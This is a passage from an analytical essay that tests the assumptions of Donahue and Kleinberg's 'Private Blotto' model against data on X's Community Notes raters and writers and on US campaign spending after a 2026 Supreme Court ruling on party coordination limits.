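Partisan targeting could explain the first row, which reflects what writers choose to work on. It explains the second row less easily. If writers had singled out Republicans without good reason, raters from both sides should have approved a smaller share of those notes, but they approved a larger one. Renault and colleagues conclude that political bias can't account for the asymmetry. However, the figures cover only posts that attracted a note, so they don't measure how much of each party's output is misleading.

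The most active raters are also the most partisan. Nudo and colleagues estimated political leanings for people who had rated at least 30 notes in the same sample. Leanings ran from −1 for someone who always sided with Democrats' posts against Republicans' to +1 for the reverse. The raters were divided into tenths by activity, and in every tenth with a reported figure, their leanings formed two clusters. On a standard measure of the distance between clusters, where anything above 2 means two distinct groups, the least active tenth scored 2.80 and the most active 4.17. The average rater leaned very slightly towards Democrats, but the most active tenth leaned towards Republicans.

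This supports Donahue and Kleinberg's assumption of two opposed groups better than most electorates do. But the measure may exaggerate the division, because a rater who happened to see only false posts by Republicans, and rated every note on them honestly, would get the most extreme Democratic score.

### One unit of effort each

Donahue and Kleinberg support this assumption with early studies in which most posts had one or two notes. The median contributor had written five notes, and the most common number was one. But the top tenth of contributors write about 58% of the notes, according to a figure cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026).

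Rating is even more concentrated. Nudo and colleagues analysed all the ratings from January 2021 to December 2025, about 184 million from 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave about four fifths of the ratings, averaging about 570 each, compared with 35 for everyone else. Nudo and colleagues also reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. In the rerun, removing ten raters took 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes out of public view. The rerun also rescored old notes whose status X would have frozen, so it shows how sensitive the algorithm is, not what readers would have seen.

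A contributor who gives hundreds of ratings is more like a colonel with a small army than a single soldier, because she can cover several posts at once or concentrate on one author. Automated accounts fit the single-soldier assumption even less well. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 of them wrote 31,464 notes, or about 1,300 each, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). These automated notes were 7.4% of all notes, and X displayed 18.0% of the automated notes, more than double the rate for notes by people.

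The assumption of a fixed total fits raters better. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that people submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. The R Street Institute likewise attributes much of the backlog to a shortage of volunteer raters. It adds that some notes with dozens of ratings are still waiting because an early check found that raters had split sharply along ideological lines. A count of notes that "need more ratings" therefore mixes neglected posts with the most contested ones, which are opposite cases in Private Blotto.

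### No coordination

Donahue and Kleinberg argue that coordination is implausible because contributors use pseudonyms, but the evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. Nudo and colleagues found that raters return to the same targets. As people rate more notes, the number of different authors whose posts they have dealt with levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if they had chosen at random. This pattern could come from people who independently dislike the same politicians or from a group that picked its targets in a private chat.

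The bridging rule gives people a reason to coordinate, because a team can't easily get a note shown without support from the other side but may be able to keep one hidden. Nudo and colleagues cite a study with artificial data in which a small minority of dishonest raters could suppress reliable notes.

X publishes every rating, so researchers could look for coordination directly. They could test whether the same people rate the same notes within minutes of each other more often than their shared interests would predict. They would also need to separate private coordination from public appeals, such as a popular account asking its followers to rate a note.

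### A cost for leaving posts unlabelled

When there are more posts than volunteers, an arrangement with at most one volunteer per post is stable in the model if volunteers dislike empty posts enough. Donahue and Kleinberg think contributors have this motive, because contributors use X themselves and dislike seeing falsehoods go uncorrected.

Readers of X can ask for a note on a post, so researchers can see which posts readers think need one. *Request a Note* (2025) found that contributors largely ignore these requests. Only 12.1% of the posts in its data received notes that requests might have prompted. Requested posts were less likely to get a note if they were about politics or science, if their tone was negative, or if their author had a paid or business account. Requested posts by Republicans were more likely to get a note than those by Democrats. So contributors' priorities differ from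 those of the readers who ask, and if leaving a post unlabelled bothers contributors, it bothers them more for some posts than for others.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) finds that posts that were harder to fact-check attracted just as many notes as easy ones, but those notes received fewer ratings. For each extra unit on the study's scale of difficulty, a note received about 6.5 fewer ratings, including about 5 fewer "helpful" ones. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not fall significantly. Raters were skipping the notes on hard claims rather than rejecting them. Writers behave roughly as the model predicts, but raters are like the people who stay at home when taking part requires more effort.

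*From Birdwatch to Community Notes* cites a finding that having a note published raises the retention of first-time contributors by 5%. About nine in ten notes are never displayed, so the programme may keep losing people who would have worked on difficult posts. Private Blotto does not model such losses because its number of agents is fixed.

Researchers mainly lack data on which posts each contributor saw and decided not to annotate. Without it, they cannot tell whether contributors chose to leave a post unlabelled or never saw it. To calculate misallocated effort, they would also need an independent measure of which posts most deserve attention. An even spread over all posts would be a poor standard, because a false post with ten million readers matters more than one with ten.

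### Coordinated and independent campaign money

Donahue and Kleinberg's other example is donors and activist groups, and the law is one obstacle to coordination among them. The Supreme Court's opinion in *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026) explains how American federal election law distinguishes coordinated from independent spending. Spending is coordinated if the spender consults or cooperates with a candidate, or acts at the candidate's request or suggestion. An independent expenditure openly supports or opposes a candidate without any such contact.

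Parties, individuals and outside groups may spend as much as they like independently of candidates. If an outside group coordinates its spending with a candidate, the money legally counts as a contribution, which is limited. Parties had a separate allowance for coordinated spending. In 2026 a party's national committee could spend between $65,300 and $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate, and between $130,600 and about $4.07 million with a Senate candidate, depending on the state.

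On June 30, 2026 the Supreme Court struck down these party limits by six votes to three, overruling its own decision of 2001. Defenders of the limits argued that a donor could otherwise get round the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion accepts that the government may prevent the exchange of money for official favours, but holds that other rules already do so. The FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al*, a summary by the agency that enforces the law, lists three that remain:

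- limits on contributions to candidates;
- a rule that money given to a party but directed to a particular candidate counts as a gift to that candidate;
- public disclosure of contributions and spending.

Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that parties could now act as alternative chequebooks for campaigns because donors can give up to $500,000 through parties but only $7,000 directly to a candidate.

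The decision makes a party more like a colonel in the models, because the party and a candidate can now plan together without a cap on what the party spends. The majority opinion mentions several things they might want to settle together, including which positions to emphasise, which voters to target and how to avoid duplicating each other's work. Greenwood (2026), in *What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties*, suggests that most political spending could move to party committees from super PACs, outside groups that can raise unlimited sums but must spend independently. This forecast appeared in a trade magazine a day after the ruling. If it is right, fewer of the large spenders will resemble the privates in the models.

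The legal line on coordination has limited relevance to Private Blotto because it concerns contact with candidates. Two outside groups can agree to divide the races between them, and so can two donors. A group can also follow instructions that a campaign has posted on its public website. Millions of small donors don't plan together because they don't know one another. In the model, a private must put her one unit in a single place, whereas a donor can give to any number of candidates, up to a fixed amount for each. This cap pushes rich donors to spread their money.

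### Prominent and hopeless races

If each race is an issue, donors on the same side sometimes crowd into races they are unlikely to win, even though they should want their money to go where it will win seats. In 2020 the Democrat Amy McGrath raised more than $90 million to run for the Senate in Kentucky against Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, and lost by almost 20 points. That year a Republican raised roughly $10 million to challenge Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in a heavily Democratic House district in New York, and lost by more than 40 points. McConnell and Ocasio-Cortez were both nationally famous. These races show that crowding happens, but people remember them because they were extreme, so they do not show how common it is.

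Whether such giving contradicts the model depends on how money affects results. Suppose the side that spends more always wins, as under the median rule. If the spending gap in every race is more than $50, a $50 gift can't change any result, so a donor can't do better by giving elsewhere. Almost any distribution of small gifts is therefore stable and consistent with the model.

Now suppose that a side's chance of winning a race is its share of the money spent there, as in the stochastic Blotto game. If your side has spent a and the other side b, each further dollar raises your chance by

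b/(a + b)²

Suppose your side has $90 million and the other side $60 million in a famous race, while each side has $2 million in an obscure one. By this formula, a dollar does about 47 times as much good in the obscure race, so a donor who cared only about the number of seats would stop giving to the famous one. The comparison assumes that the races are equally winnable apart from the money. If voters in the famous race already heavily favour the other side, the difference is even larger.

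Research gives some support to the idea that larger donors choose strategically. In 2008 James Gimpel, Frances Lee and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz studied donations to congressional candidates from people outside their districts, and concluded that these donors gave mainly for partisan and strategic reasons rather than to buy access or express an identity. But federal records name donors only when their gifts to a campaign add up to more than $200, so traditional studies of this kind offer little evidence about small donors.

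In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most individual contributions are made by people who value taking part in politics for its own sake, not as an investment in results. Someone who gives $50 to defeat a politician she dislikes may be satisfied even if the attempt fails. This would explain why small donors give at all, since in the version of Private Blotto with costly effort, a donor who cares only about results would keep the $50.

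Fundraising appeals offer a different explanation. Emails about famous opponents are effective, and a donor who has heard of only one race can't compare it with others. She may also believe an appeal that describes a hopeless race as close. In that case she is trying to win seats but is poorly informed. Giving to a hopeless race can also be sensible if it forces the other side to spend money there that it would have used elsewhere.

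The list of donations can't separate these motives, because it records where the money went but not which appeals each donor received or what chance she thought the candidate had. A fundraiser could test them by telling a random half of its donors the forecast for each race and how much money each candidate already had. If these donors moved their gifts to closer races, the crowding would have come mainly from poor information. If they gave as before, expressive giving would be the better explanation. Smaller gifts are easier to trace than they used to be, because the online platforms that handle many of them report even those below $200.

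Outside groups are better informed, so ignorance is less likely to explain what they do. Their distinctive advertisements, described earlier, suggest that some pursue their own causes, but do not show whether they choose hopeless races. Testing that would require comparing each group's spending with the forecasts on the day it spent the money, since a race that ended in a landslide may have looked close in September.

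The 2026 ruling makes it possible to test the legal explanation. If parties and candidates used to duplicate each other's work because the law limited their joint planning, their advertisements should now overlap less in theme and timing. The November 2026 midterms were the first general elections after the decision, but campaigns had only four months to adjust, so the 2028 elections should be more informative.
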